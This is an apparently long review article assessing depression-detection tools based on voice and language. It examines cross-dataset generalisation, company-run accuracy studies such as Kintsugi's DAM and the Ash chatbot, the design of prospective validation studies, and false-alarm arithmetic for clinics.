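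The researchers then trained real models on six different numerical representations of the sound. On the pooled data, the AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.73. When the models were trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, the AUCs fell to between 0.43 and 0.48, no better than guessing. For one representation, removing people until every dataset had the same share of depressed speakers shrank the gap between pooled and held-out AUCs from 0.206 to 0.023. Removing a similar number of people without evening out the shares left the gap at 0.209, so the smaller sample did not explain the change. These were simple classifiers, and the two smallest datasets had only 10 and 11 depressed speakers, so more elaborate models might do better on a new dataset, but a good score on pooled data doesn't show that they would.

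### Near-perfect models on other datasets

Ishikawa and Duke tested two published models with near-perfect scores, unchanged, on datasets their developers had not used. The first model converts each question and answer in a Chinese interview transcript into a list of numbers, estimates a probability of depression from each list, and averages the probabilities. It classifies a person as depressed if the average is at least 0.5. On CMDC, the dataset its developers used, the model had an F1 of about 0.95 and an AUC of about 0.98, with no person in both the training and test data.

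| Test data | People | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA (Chinese) | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| PDCH (Chinese), Hamilton score of 8 or more | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| PDCH, Hamilton score of 17 or more | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| PDCH, Hamilton score of 24 or more | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| E-DAIC (English) | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| ANDROIDS (Italian) | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |

Macro-F1 depends on the threshold but AUC does not, so the two measures reveal different failures. On MODMA, the model still ranked people somewhat better than chance, so part of the problem was probably the threshold, which a clinic could change. On PDCH, the AUC was close to 0.5 or below it, which means the model ranked people no better than chance, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

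The three PDCH rows use the same 62 patients and the same model outputs, and differ only in the Hamilton score cutoff for depression. As the cutoff rises, macro-F1 more than triples while the AUC gets worse. This pattern fits a model that labelled all 62 patients as not depressed, because a higher cutoff makes more of those labels correct. On E-DAIC, the model seems to have labelled all 275 participants as depressed, since a rule that does this would get a macro-F1 of exactly 0.238.

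The second model combines a voice model and a text model to analyse Italian interviews. Its macro-F1 was 0.955 on its home dataset, ANDROIDS, but between 0.238 and 0.503 on the four other datasets. On the Chinese CMDC interviews, the voice model alone did better, with a macro-F1 of 0.647 and an AUC of 0.768, while the text model's AUC was 0.288.

The Italian system's poor results in Chinese and English were predictable because its text half builds on a language model for Italian, so they reveal little about text models in general. Ishikawa and Duke base their argument on the Chinese model's results in Chinese, which a language mismatch cannot explain. But those tests involved only 36 and 62 people, and the researchers don't claim to know why each one failed. The datasets also differ in how the interviews were run, who took part and what counted as depression.

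Estimating a severity score may be harder than classifying people as depressed or not. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) tested models of facial movement across a German trial and the American dataset E-DAIC. In one configuration, a classifier trained on the German participants reached an AUC of 0.70 on E-DAIC, even though the German labels came from diagnostic interviews and the E-DAIC labels from the PHQ-8. The models that estimated severity scores lost nearly all their accuracy when tested on the other dataset.

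### Two German clinics with the same speaking task

Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026), in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, removed many of the differences that complicate such comparisons. They recorded people at psychiatric departments in Aachen and Oldenburg. All participants spoke German, clinicians at both sites diagnosed depression by the same criteria, and a tablet played the same instructions to talk for a minute about a positive event in their lives, then about a negative one.

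In an earlier study in Aachen, the group separated patients from healthy volunteers with an AUC of 0.93. They then trained new models on the 96 Aachen participants and tested them on 39 people in Oldenburg, where the speech model's AUC was 0.63. It flagged 19 of the 20 patients but also 13 of the 19 healthy volunteers. A model using only age, sex and years of education reached 0.67, and the Beck Depression Inventory, a self-report questionnaire, reached 0.82. With so few people, these estimates are too imprecise to rank the models with confidence, but they give no sign that the recordings added anything to age, sex and education.

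Shimmer, the small irregularities in loudness, may help explain what went wrong. When telling the negative story, Aachen patients had more shimmer than healthy volunteers (14.7 against 12.7), but Oldenburg patients had less (14.7 against 16.9). Healthy people in Oldenburg had more shimmer than depressed people in Aachen, so a model that had learned in Aachen to treat high shimmer as a sign of depression would wrongly classify many healthy people in Oldenburg as depressed.

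Menne and colleagues attribute the opposite shimmer results in the two cities to recording conditions. They argue that poorer control of the vocal cords should raise shimmer everywhere. Aachen used an iPad and Oldenburg a Samsung tablet, and neither site fixed the distance between mouth and microphone. The groups also differed. Oldenburg's healthy volunteers were 42 years old on average and Aachen's were 26, and Oldenburg's patients had milder symptoms. But if the equipment was responsible, switching tablets could make a validated tool less accurate.

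### Two reported successes

Some models have done well on new data. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DepressLLM*, collected 3,699 spoken accounts of happy and distressing memories in South Korea and used most of them to train general-purpose language models to estimate PHQ-9 scores. The model assigns a probability to every possible score from 0 to 27, and the probabilities for scores of 10 or more are added to give the estimated chance of depression. The version built on GPT-4.1 had an AUC of 0.835 on Korean accounts held back from training and 0.880 on the American interviews in DAIC-WOZ.

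The comparison with plain GPT-4.1 makes this result less surprising. On the Korean accounts, training raised the AUC from 0.724 to 0.835. On DAIC-WOZ, GPT-4.1 already reached 0.875 without the Korean training, which added almost nothing at the cutoff of 10. Moon and colleagues note that people in those interviews often mention symptoms, diagnoses and treatment outright. A capable language model can interpret such statements whatever accounts it was trained on. The success on DAIC-WOZ therefore probably depends on patients talking openly about their symptoms.

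Otani, Aguiar and colleagues (2026) report a success with voice alone in *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*. They trained seven kinds of model on WhatsApp messages from 86 Brazilians, then tested them on 74 people at another institution. Conditions differed considerably from training, as the test group used their own phones, had a different diagnostic interview and did different speaking tasks. The best AUC was 0.92 for women describing their past week and 0.78 for men counting from one to ten.

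These are the best results from seven models, two tasks and two groups, with no more than 17 depressed people in each group. For men describing their week, the seven AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.75. The researchers also seem to have chosen the cutoff on the test data, because the paper's graphs show it placed where it best separates the depressed and healthy people in the test group. A favourable cutoff would raise the main AUCs, since each is the average of sensitivity and specificity at a single cutoff.

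Otani and colleagues compared diagnosed patients with volunteers who had no mental disorder. Telling these groups apart is easier than the task in a clinic, where many of the people without depression are anxious, grieving or exhausted. Menne and colleagues also compared patients with healthy volunteers, but their model did poorly even on this easier task.

### One voice model and two questionnaires

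When a model fails on a new dataset, the speakers, the speaking task and the questionnaire have usually all changed. In *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026) could change only the questionnaire because their participants had filled in two.

The researchers used an online survey panel to recruit people in the United States who were about 22 weeks pregnant, and analysed data from 316 of them. Participants recorded themselves in a web browser doing a sound check, talking about their pregnancy, reading a passage aloud and talking about something else. They then completed the PHQ-8 and a modified version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire for pregnancy and the months after birth that focuses on mood and worry.

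Wiley and colleagues preregistered their main test, which was whether a model could identify from the reading passage who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. The model combined 375 voice measurements with a numerical description of the participant's neighbourhood, based on zip code. Its AUC was 0.494 (95% confidence interval 0.431 to 0.560), and it flagged 64% of participants above the cutoff and 62% of those below it. They also tested every combination of four speaking tasks and four definitions of depression, and none of the 16 did better than chance after correction for the number of tests. A voice-only version did no better on DAIC-WOZ (0.505) or E-DAIC (0.478).

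Wiley and colleagues also tested a much larger voice model, the Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM), without retraining it. DAM came from Kintsugi, a company that made its work freely available when it closed. According to the model card, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, the training data were about 863 hours of speech from some 35,000 people, most of it in American English, with PHQ-9 scores as the depression labels. DAM uses the sound of the voice, not the words.

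| Speakers | Speech | Questionnaire and cutoff | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 DAIC-WOZ participants | Interview | PHQ-8, 10 or more | 0.706 (0.620–0.785) |
| 219 E-DAIC participants | Interview | PHQ-8, 10 or more | 0.708 (0.627–0.789) |
| 136 pregnant participants | Recordings made at home or elsewhere in a browser | PHQ-8, 10 or more | 0.510 (0.411–0.609) |
| The same 136 | The same recordings | Modified Edinburgh scale, 10 or more | 0.645 (0.541–0.744) |

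The two interview results are not independent, because many of the same people are in both datasets. The last two rows give the most useful comparison, because the people, recordings and model are identical. DAM did no better than chance against the PHQ-8. It did better than chance against the modified Edinburgh scale, but an AUC of 0.645 still means that it ranked about one pair of participants in three in the wrong order. DAM did better on the Edinburgh scale even though it was trained on PHQ-9 scores, and the PHQ-9 is much closer to the PHQ-8.

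Wiley and colleagues suggest that the voice reflects distress and that pregnancy distorts the PHQ-8. Suppose a woman halfway through her pregnancy sleeps badly, feels tired and eats far more than usual nearly every day. Those three answers give her 9 points, and trouble concentrating on several days adds one more, which brings her to the cutoff of 10 even if her mood is fine. A model that responds to low mood would correctly give her a low score, but that score would count as an error when compared with her PHQ-8 result. In other adults, the same bodily symptoms are more likely to come from depression, which could be why DAM did better on the interviews.

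The answers to individual questions provide some support. DAM's scores correlated weakly with crying (0.26), sadness (0.21) and feeling overwhelmed (0.20) on the Edinburgh scale. Of the 17 questions examined, only crying remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Menne and colleagues similarly found that only one of several groups of Beck questions, covering crying, indecision and loss of pleasure and interest, was reliably related to how people spoke, specifically to the timing of their speech. But the two studies' results differ on pleasure, since DAM's scores had almost no relation to the Edinburgh questions about it.

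The explanation that DAM simply picks up low mood and misses bodily symptoms also does not fully account for the PHQ-8 results. DAM's scores were also nearly unrelated to the question about feeling down, depressed or hopeless. The answer they correlated with most was tiredness, a bodily symptom, at 0.11.

Another reason for caution is that Wiley and colleagues had not planned the comparison between questionnaires in advance. The difference in AUC was 0.135, with an interval of 0.019 to 0.248, so the true difference could be very small. The study also used a nonstandard version of the Edinburgh scale. It left out the question on self-harm, and the website offered the same four answers for every question instead of each question's own, so the researchers had to rescore the responses. The scores were consistent with one another and agreed reasonably well with the PHQ-8, but nobody has validated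 the usual cutoffs for this version. The participants were also far from typical. Of the 316 participants, 56% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, while earlier pooled research found that about 21% of pregnant people have depression.

The speaking task may also have affected DAM's accuracy. Against the modified Edinburgh scale, its AUC was 0.653 when participants talked about their pregnancy, 0.597 when they talked about another topic and 0.544 when they read aloud. The intervals overlap widely and the researchers did not formally compare the tasks, but the order makes sense for a model trained mainly on people talking freely. Developers who collect read speech because it is easy to standardise may get less accurate results.

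A therapist using DAM could not tell from its scores that it had stopped working, because they were spread in much the same way whether the AUC was 0.71 or 0.51. A separate classifier could provide a warning. Wiley and colleagues trained one to distinguish the pregnancy recordings from the DAIC interviews, and it reached an AUC of almost 0.9. A product could use a similar check to withhold a score when a recording looks unlike the ones in its validation study.

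### What a validation claim has to name

Wiley and colleagues recommend that people who claim to have validated a voice tool name the population, the speaking task and the questionnaire together. "DAM detects depression with an AUC of 0.71" omits all three. A usable version would be: "In American adults answering an animated interviewer's questions, DAM ranked those with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more above the others 71% of the time." A midwife can see from the second version that the result doesn't cover her patients.

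The claim should also state the questionnaire cutoff, as the PDCH results show, and the tool's own threshold. DAM's model card includes software that lets users set their own thresholds. An AUC measured by others does not validate the threshold a clinic picks, so the clinic would need to report sensitivity and specificity at that threshold separately. For voice tools, the developer should also describe the recording equipment.

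According to Muntean-Codrea and colleagues, agreement with a questionnaire should not be presented as a claim about diagnosis, a problem that engineering papers seldom acknowledge. Wiley and colleagues want the next studies to use a structured clinical interview instead. For a tool meant to run during weekly psychotherapy, the relevant claim would be that it agrees with such an interview when used with therapy patients in ordinary sessions. None of the transfer tests described here combined all three.

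## Accuracy studies in real users and patients

A tool for therapy will have to work on people who are talking to someone for their own reasons. Three large studies come progressively closer to testing such people. Kintsugi tested paid volunteers who recorded themselves, Ellipsis Health tested health plan members during phone calls with their case managers, and Slingshot AI tested users of its therapy chatbot. Employees of each company helped write the paper on its tool. All three studies used the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9, rather than a diagnosis, as the reference standard.

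### Volunteers recruited through social media

Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, recruited adults in the United States and Canada through Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 online, spent at least 25 seconds answering "How was your day?" on their own device, and received five dollars. The tool was a Kintsugi product that came before DAM, the voice model that did no better than chance against the PHQ-8 in pregnancy. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and owned part of it.

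The researchers analyzed data from only 14,898 of the 85,530 people who enrolled. They removed 64,058 for failing at least one entry requirement. Many of these may have been duplicate or fraudulent entries, which paid online surveys tend to attract. They removed another 6,574, nearly a third of those who met the requirements, because of invalid audio files. A clinic that relies on recordings made at home could lose a similar share, although its staff could ask patients to try again.

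The researchers trained the model on 10,442 of the remaining participants and tested it on the other 4,456. The model gave each person one of three results: signs of depression detected, signs not detected, or "Further Evaluation Recommended" when its score fell in between. Among the 3,536 people who got one of the first two results, sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity 73.5% for a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. Both figures exclude the other 920 people, about one in five, whose results were indeterminate.

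The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how many people fell into each category. The numbers below are rounded and assume that 45% of the test group scored 10 or more, as in the whole sample.

| | Flagged | Indeterminate | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 1,150 | 390 | 460 | 2,000 |
| PHQ-9 below 10 | 510 | 530 | 1,410 | 2,450 |

The tool's accuracy in practice depends on how a clinic handles indeterminate results. If staff followed up on all of them, they would reach about 77% of the people above the cutoff, but also 42% of the people below it. If staff ignored them, they would reach only about 57% of the people above the cutoff.

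Some of the people the tool missed were well above the cutoff. *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025) reports that those it missed had an average PHQ-9 score of 14.2, just below the moderately severe band. If the tool had missed only people just above the cutoff, the average would have been closer to 10 or 11.

Mazur and colleagues set the tool's two thresholds to keep both false positives and false negatives low, but they do not say which data they used. If they used the test group, the reported accuracy is somewhat too high. The volunteers also differed from ordinary patients. About 45% scored above the cutoff, compared with the 8.6% rate of major depressive episodes that the researchers cite for the United States. The researchers suspect that depressed people were more likely to join a study about depression.

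Kintsugi's machine-learning team later tested DAM itself on 5,353 people who had talked about neutral subjects such as a favourite holiday or sport. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026) reports that sensitivity and specificity were both 71.1%, averaged over PHQ-9 cutoffs of 10 and 15. Comparing this directly with the earlier result slightly understates DAM's performance, because this test left nobody out as indeterminate. However, the researchers chose the threshold from the test data, at the point where sensitivity and specificity were equal.

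Although DAM processes only sound, its developers trained part of it to imitate a text model's internal representation of what people had said. They then cloned the voices in 590 recordings and had every clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. The AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, which suggests that DAM had relied partly on what people said, although artificial voices reading a novel may also carry less of whatever the model detects in real speech.

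DAM also gives an anxiety score. The correlation between its depression and anxiety scores was 0.999, compared with 0.846 for the questionnaires, and Abramenko and colleagues cannot explain the difference. DAM's two scores carry almost the same information, so a therapist could not use them to tell whether a patient is mainly depressed or mainly anxious.

### Telephone calls with case managers

Some health insurers employ case managers who phone members to help them look after their health. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, used recordings of these calls from Highmark Health, an American company that both insures and treats patients. The calls were made between 2019 and early 2023, and the members had agreed to recording for quality and training purposes. Because they had not volunteered for a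 depression study, they were more like ordinary patients than Kintsugi's participants were. Most of the members spoke to a case manager licensed in mental health.

The case managers asked the PHQ-9 questions aloud during the calls, and the answers to the first eight were used to calculate the reference scores. Annotators for Ellipsis Health marked the questionnaire in each call. The company then deleted it from the transcript and covered it with white noise in the recording. Its model combines an estimate based on the sound of the member's voice with one based on the words.

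Of 2,083 calls with complete answers, 2,007 remained after exclusions. Ellipsis received the scores for 1,336 of them and used these to adjust its model. For the other 671, it had to submit its estimates before it saw the scores. This is a strength of the study because Ellipsis could not have fitted its model to those scores.

On those 671 calls, the AUC was 0.85 for a PHQ-8 cutoff of 5, 0.81 for 10, and 0.79 for both 15 and 20. (The abstract gives a range of 0.79 to 0.83, which excludes the 0.85.) The mean absolute error was 4.06 points. At the cutoff of 10, sensitivity and specificity were both 72%, but as with DAM, these figures are for the threshold that made the two equal in the test calls.

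The main concern is that the model could still pick up traces of the questionnaire. The software that separated the two voices sometimes failed, and Karlin and colleagues acknowledge that this affected the removal of the questions and answers. An answer such as "nearly every day" left in a transcript would be a strong clue. The text part of the model also processed the case manager's words. If the case manager offered a referral after a member gave worrying answers, that offer could raise the estimate, much as the interviewer's follow-up questions can in DAIC-WOZ.

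Deleting the questionnaire also leaves in place any effect it had on the rest of the call. Someone who has just answered questions about sleep, appetite and mood may well go on talking about them. Karlin and colleagues hope to use the tool in place of the PHQ-9, which took up nearly 20% of call time. Members might say less about their symptoms in calls without the questionnaire, and the study could not test the model's accuracy on such calls.

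The researchers also looked at whether the questionnaire might be at fault when it disagreed with the model. They picked out 42 calls in which the two differed by at least two severity bands and had five licensed therapists listen to them. The therapists did not know either score, and their ratings fitted the model's estimate twice as often as the questionnaire's. But the therapists did not hear the questionnaire section either, so they were judging from the same incomplete material as the model. A separate diagnostic interview would have been a fairer referee. (The number 42 is also hard to square with the average error. It is about 3% of the calls Ellipsis used to adjust its model, while the Ash model, with a similar average error, was at least two bands off for 12% of users.)

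The model tended to underestimate how depressed people with severe depression were. Karlin and colleagues think this is because it had few severe cases to learn from. The Ash study suggests that this cannot be the whole explanation, because users in the severe band were the largest group in its data and the model underestimated their depression too.

### Users of an AI therapy product

The Ash study is closest of the three to therapy, because users wrote to the chatbot about their problems, often over several days. Slingshot AI collected 4,976 PHQ-9 scores from people before their first conversation. Tieleman and colleagues kept the 3,953 users who answered every question and then exchanged at least ten messages in their first week. All the authors own equity in Slingshot AI. The conversations and code are private, so nobody outside the company can check the analysis.

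The table shows how the model placed the 422 users in the test group.

| Band on the questionnaire | Estimated minimal | Estimated mild | Estimated moderate | Estimated moderately severe | Estimated severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (29 users) | 1 | 18 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Mild (54) | 0 | 31 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Moderate (92) | 1 | 13 | 46 | 23 | 9 |
| Moderately severe (120) | 0 | 7 | 35 | 54 | 24 |
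| Severe (127) | 0 | 2 | 18 | 56 | 51 |

The model put 183 users, or 43%, in the right band, and 88% were no more than one band off. The most worrying errors are in the bottom row, where it rated 20 severely depressed users as moderate or mild. At the cutoff of 10, sensitivity was 92%. (The table implies a specificity of 60%, not the reported 64%, probably because the researchers rounded the estimates before sorting them into bands.)

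#### The pull toward the average

The model rated people with few symptoms too high and people with severe symptoms too low. Any model trained to minimise error will tend to do this when the conversation contains too little information to determine the score. Suppose ten users write much the same things in their first week, but five of them scored 12 on the questionnaire and five scored 22. The estimate that minimises squared error is 17 for all ten, which is 5 points too high for the first five and 5 points too low for the others.

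The estimates move closer to the training group's average when users' words contain less information about severity. The average questionnaire score in the Ash study was about 16. A developer could spread the estimates out afterwards, but that would not add information. For example, if the model gave all ten users a 22, it would be right about five and off by 10 points for the other five.

Tieleman and colleagues tried to reduce the pull by adding users with low estimated scores to the training data and, in some versions, by giving rare bands more weight. The average error, with each band counted equally, fell from 4.67 to 4.22 points, and the table already reflects this improvement.

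The pull also helps put an average error of 4 points in perspective. In both the Highmark and the Ash data, the scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so giving every person the group's average score would produce an average error of about 5 points. The models do better than that, but not by much. Their AUCs are better evidence that they detect something about depression.

#### The people who skip the questionnaire

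The Ash model is meant to estimate scores for users who do not fill in the questionnaire, but the researchers could measure its accuracy only on users who did. Tieleman and colleagues acknowledge that the users who filled it in are neither a majority nor a random sample. Someone who skips a form about her symptoms may also avoid the subject in conversation, which would make her harder to score. The training data included some users who skipped the questionnaire, but other models estimated their scores, so those scores cannot be used to check the Ash model's accuracy. Slingshot AI could measure its accuracy for these users by inviting a random sample of them to a paid interview.

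The results may not carry over to therapy with a person, either. The Ash model's estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67, but Tieleman and colleagues cite three studies of psychotherapy transcripts in which language and symptom severity correlated at 0.45 or lower. Those studies used older methods, so better software may explain some of the difference. People may also describe their symptoms more plainly to a chatbot than to a therapist who already knows about them.

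#### Questionnaire answers that contradict the conversation

Some of the model's apparent errors could be errors in users' questionnaire answers. A user might answer "not at all" to the question about sleep problems and then tell Ash about lying awake. To estimate how many errors were of this kind, the researchers gave another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, the conversations and PHQ-9 answers of 750 users from the training group and asked it to look for evidence for and against each score.

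| Band on the questionnaire | Users | Conversation contradicts the score | Same answer to all nine questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 51 | 33.3% | 25.5% |
| Mild | 180 | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| Moderate | 178 | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Moderately severe | 167 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Severe | 174 | 7.5% | 13.2% |

Everyone in the minimal band who gave the same answer to all nine questions had answered zero. Some may have clicked through the form to reach the chatbot. If a third of the minimal scores are wrong, those errors partly explain the model's poor results in that band. Wrong scores would explain much less of the model's error in severe depression, where only 7.5% of the scores conflicted with the conversation but the model put 60% of users in too low a band.

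The audit also has weaknesses. The paper reports no check of the verdicts by clinicians. People open a mental health app to talk about what is wrong, so even someone who is mostly fine may sound worse there than on a form. The PHQ-9 also asks about the two weeks before the first conversation, while the messages come from the week after it. When the audit finds a contradiction between the questionnaire and the conversation, only an independent assessment, such as a diagnostic interview, could show which is closer to the truth.

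### How a prospective accuracy study works

In all three studies, researchers trained or adjusted a model on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest. A prospective accuracy study instead tests a finished tool, with fixed thresholds, on newly recruited people. Kintsugi planned such a study to support its application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to MedPath's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, a copy of the registry entry, the company planned to recruit up to 1,000 English-speaking adults in the United States and have a clinician interview each of them using the SCID-5. The study had a single arm, with no comparison group, which is normal for a study of accuracy.

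*Recruitment* determines how difficult the test is. The best method is usually consecutive recruitment, which means inviting every eligible patient who arrives at a clinic during a set period. It brings in all kinds of patients, including the mildly depressed, in the proportions the clinic sees. Kintsugi's two earlier interview studies instead aimed for an even split between depressed and healthy participants. *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study*, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists helping to reach a roughly 50/50 mix as a condition of entry. A rule like this can make the test easier by leaving out people who fall between the two groups.

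The pivotal study dropped that condition. Participants had to report some disruption to their daily lives, such as missed appointments or trouble concentrating, which makes them more like people who seek help. They were still volunteers in an online study, not consecutive patients. Kintsugi also excluded anyone who had ever had a stroke or traumatic brain injury, had a voice disorder, or had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day. These exclusions make sense for a voice tool, but they leave clinics with no evidence about its accuracy in such patients.

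*Blinding* keeps the tool's result and the clinician's diagnosis independent. If a psychologist knows that the software has detected signs of depression, she may probe harder and count a doubtful symptom as present, which would make the tool seem more accurate than it is. The people running the software must not know the diagnosis either, or they might discard an inconvenient recording as too noisy. In slides for the FDA, Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, described the pivotal study as double-blind (Chang, in *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*).

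*A target set in advance* stops researchers from deciding afterwards what counts as success. Kintsugi set a target of at least 70% for the lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals for both sensitivity and specificity. This is stricter than requiring the measured values to reach 70%. With 300 depressed participants, for example, the device would have to flag about 75% of them to meet the sensitivity target.

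However, according to MedPath, the target applied only to participants who got a result from the device and whose diagnosis the clinicians were highly confident about. Both conditions exclude difficult cases. Doubtful diagnoses are common in practice, and they are the ones clinicians would most want help with. Kintsugi did plan to report, as secondary outcomes, the accuracy for all the diagnoses and the share of people without a result.

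Counting *indeterminate results* can greatly change a tool's measured accuracy. In the slides, Chang mentions an indeterminate rate of 35% and argues that a tool that gave a result for the other 65% of patients would still be a huge improvement, since under 4% of primary care visits include mental health screening. Suppose such a tool were right about 75% of the people it classified. Out of every 100 patients, it would be right about 49, wrong about 16 and give no answer for 35. Reporting only the 75% would obscure that the tool correctly classified fewer than half of all patients.

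A developer can also raise the published accuracy by letting the tool return more indeterminate results. The software released with DAM lets users set the largest acceptable share of indeterminate results, such as 20% or 35%, and then finds suitable thresholds. Two versions of the same model can therefore have quite different accuracy figures even though neither is better at recognising depression. A fair report would give the full results table, including the indeterminate column, and state what clinicians should do for people with indeterminate results.

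### The missing results of Kintsugi's interview studies

Kintsugi registered three studies that compared its device with a diagnostic interview.

| Study | Participants | Speech given to the device | Last listed status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 2022–2023 | 132 people in California | Audio from the diagnostic interview itself | Completed |
| Pilot study | Up to 500 | Answers to three prompts, recorded on the day of the interview | Active, no longer recruiting |
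| Pivotal study, from March 2025 | Up to 1,000 | Not specified in the registry entry | Recruiting |

The first study has a design problem. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Study*, the device processed audio recorded during the SCID. It therefore analyzed the same answers about symptoms that the clinician used to make the diagnosis. In everyday use, nobody would need the device after a full diagnostic interview. Recording separate answers to prompts, as in the pilot study, is a better test.

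None of the three studies seems to have published results. The slides mention that Kintsugi discussed pilot results with the FDA in 2023, but they contain no figures. They do mention 75% for both sensitivity and specificity, but only as a hypothetical lower bound for a model that matched the SCID-5 perfectly. Next to it is a kappa of 0.28, without a source. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect.)

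Outsiders know least about the pivotal study, the most informative of Kintsugi's studies. It may have finished, but the public record does not show it. Syfrah (2025), a site that copies registry entries, gives a planned completion date of 1 November 2025 and a last update in April of that year. The slides describe the device as already validated in the pivotal study. Kintsugi then closed, and Chang's farewell letter in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* does not give the study's results. Abramenko and colleagues, who used only material Kintsugi had made public, compare DAM with questionnaires, not with the SCID.

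### Other studies against a clinical diagnosis

No other developer in any country seems to have published a fully prospective accuracy study against a diagnostic interview. The best evidence for this is the review of voice tools by Muntean-Codrea and colleagues, who searched for studies up to March 2026 and found at most three evaluations that came close. Their search could have missed a study of text or combined tools.

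The German test by Menne and colleagues and the Brazilian test by Otani and colleagues have part of the design, since both used clinical diagnoses at a second institution, but neither included the mix of patients that a clinic sees. Scimex's *AI may be able to detect depression from your Whatsapp voice notes* reports that the patients' messages in the Brazilian training data were ones they had sent to their doctors' offices while they had symptoms, whereas the healthy volunteers chose everyday messages to share. A model trained on these messages could learn to separate the two groups by how people sound when they contact a doctor. The researchers removed this difference from the test data by giving both groups the same speaking tasks, which may be one reason the test results varied so much between tasks and between men and women.

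*The VOICE-DEP study protocol* (2026) describes a plan to analyse both voice and language in medical interviews, to support the diagnosis of major depression and to follow patients over time. The follow-up would be especially useful for therapy, because Kintsugi's studies and the Highmark and Ash studies all compared each person's estimate with a single assessment.

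## What calculation shows about accuracy and clinical decisions

A clinic considering one of these tools would want to know how many of its alerts will be wrong, and whether a rising score means a patient is getting worse. Published accuracy figures describe the people in the study, so the clinic can't read either answer directly from them. It can roughly estimate both with simple arithmetic, as long as the assumptions are clear.

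### False alarms when depression is less common

In the study by Mazur and colleagues, 69% of the people flagged by the Kintsugi voice tool scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, but about 45% of all the volunteers scored that high. Suppose a clinic uses the tool on 1,000 adults, 86 of whom are depressed, matching the 8.6% American rate of major depressive episodes that the researchers cite. Assume sensitivity stays at 71.3% and specificity at 73.5%, and the tool gives everyone a yes or a no.

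| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 61 | 242 | 303 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 672 | 697 |
| Total | 86 | 914 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 61 out of 303, or 20%, even though the tool is no worse than it was in the study. A depressed person is 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as someone who isn't depressed (71.3% against 26.5%), so a flag multiplies the odds of depression by 2.7 in any group. In the clinic, the odds go from about 11 to 1 against to 4 to 1 against, and among the volunteers they go from slightly below even to about 2 to 1 in favour.

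| Share of the group who are cases | Chance that a flagged person is a case | Chance that an unflagged person is a case |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | 20% | 4% |
| 24.6% | 47% | 11% |
| 45% | 69% | 24% |
| 80% | 91% | 61% |

The group in the last row resembles the users of the Ash chatbot, most of whom scored above the cutoff. In such a group, nearly everyone the tool flags is a case, but so are more than half of the people it doesn't flag.

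The 20% figure mixes two definitions of depression, because the 8.6% refers to major depressive episodes while the tool's accuracy was measured against a questionnaire. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020) pooled 44 studies in which 9,242 people completed both the PHQ-9 questionnaire and the SCID interview, in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*. About 24.6% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, but only 12.1% had major depression according to the SCID. The 24.6% row is the better guide for a clinic that wants to know who would score 10 or more.

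Sensitivity and specificity may also change in a general population. The median PHQ-9 score in the Kintsugi test group was 9, so many people were close to the cutoff, where errors are most likely. A general population has more people with very low scores, so the tool might give fewer false alarms.

Indeterminate results add to the clinic's work. At the overall rate in the study, about 206 of the 1,000 people would get an indeterminate result. If staff followed up everyone whose result was flagged or indeterminate, they would assess about 450 people to find 66 of the 86 cases.

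### Apparent change in patients who haven't changed

The Ash model's estimates were off by 3.98 points on average. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times that, or 5 points. Measuring change takes two estimates, each with its own error. The standard deviation of the error in the change is 5 × √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are the same both times, in which case they cancel.

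This table shows how many patients whose depression hadn't changed would appear to have improved or worsened by a meaningful amount (5 points or more).

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the error in change | Unchanged patients who appear to move 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 points | 48% |
| 0.3 | 5.9 | 40% |
| 0.55 | 4.7 | 29% |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 3% |

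Nobody knows which row applies to the Ash model, because each user had only one questionnaire score. The errors that Li and colleagues reported for simulated counselling clients imply a correlation of about 0.3, though the clients' scores were changing.

The model's pull toward the average should make its errors more consistent. A user who stays at 24 will tend to get an estimate that is too low both times, so the two errors will partly cancel. The model's estimates have a correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores. If the estimates behave like those of an ordinary regression, the pull alone gives a correlation between errors of 1 − 0.67², or about 0.55.

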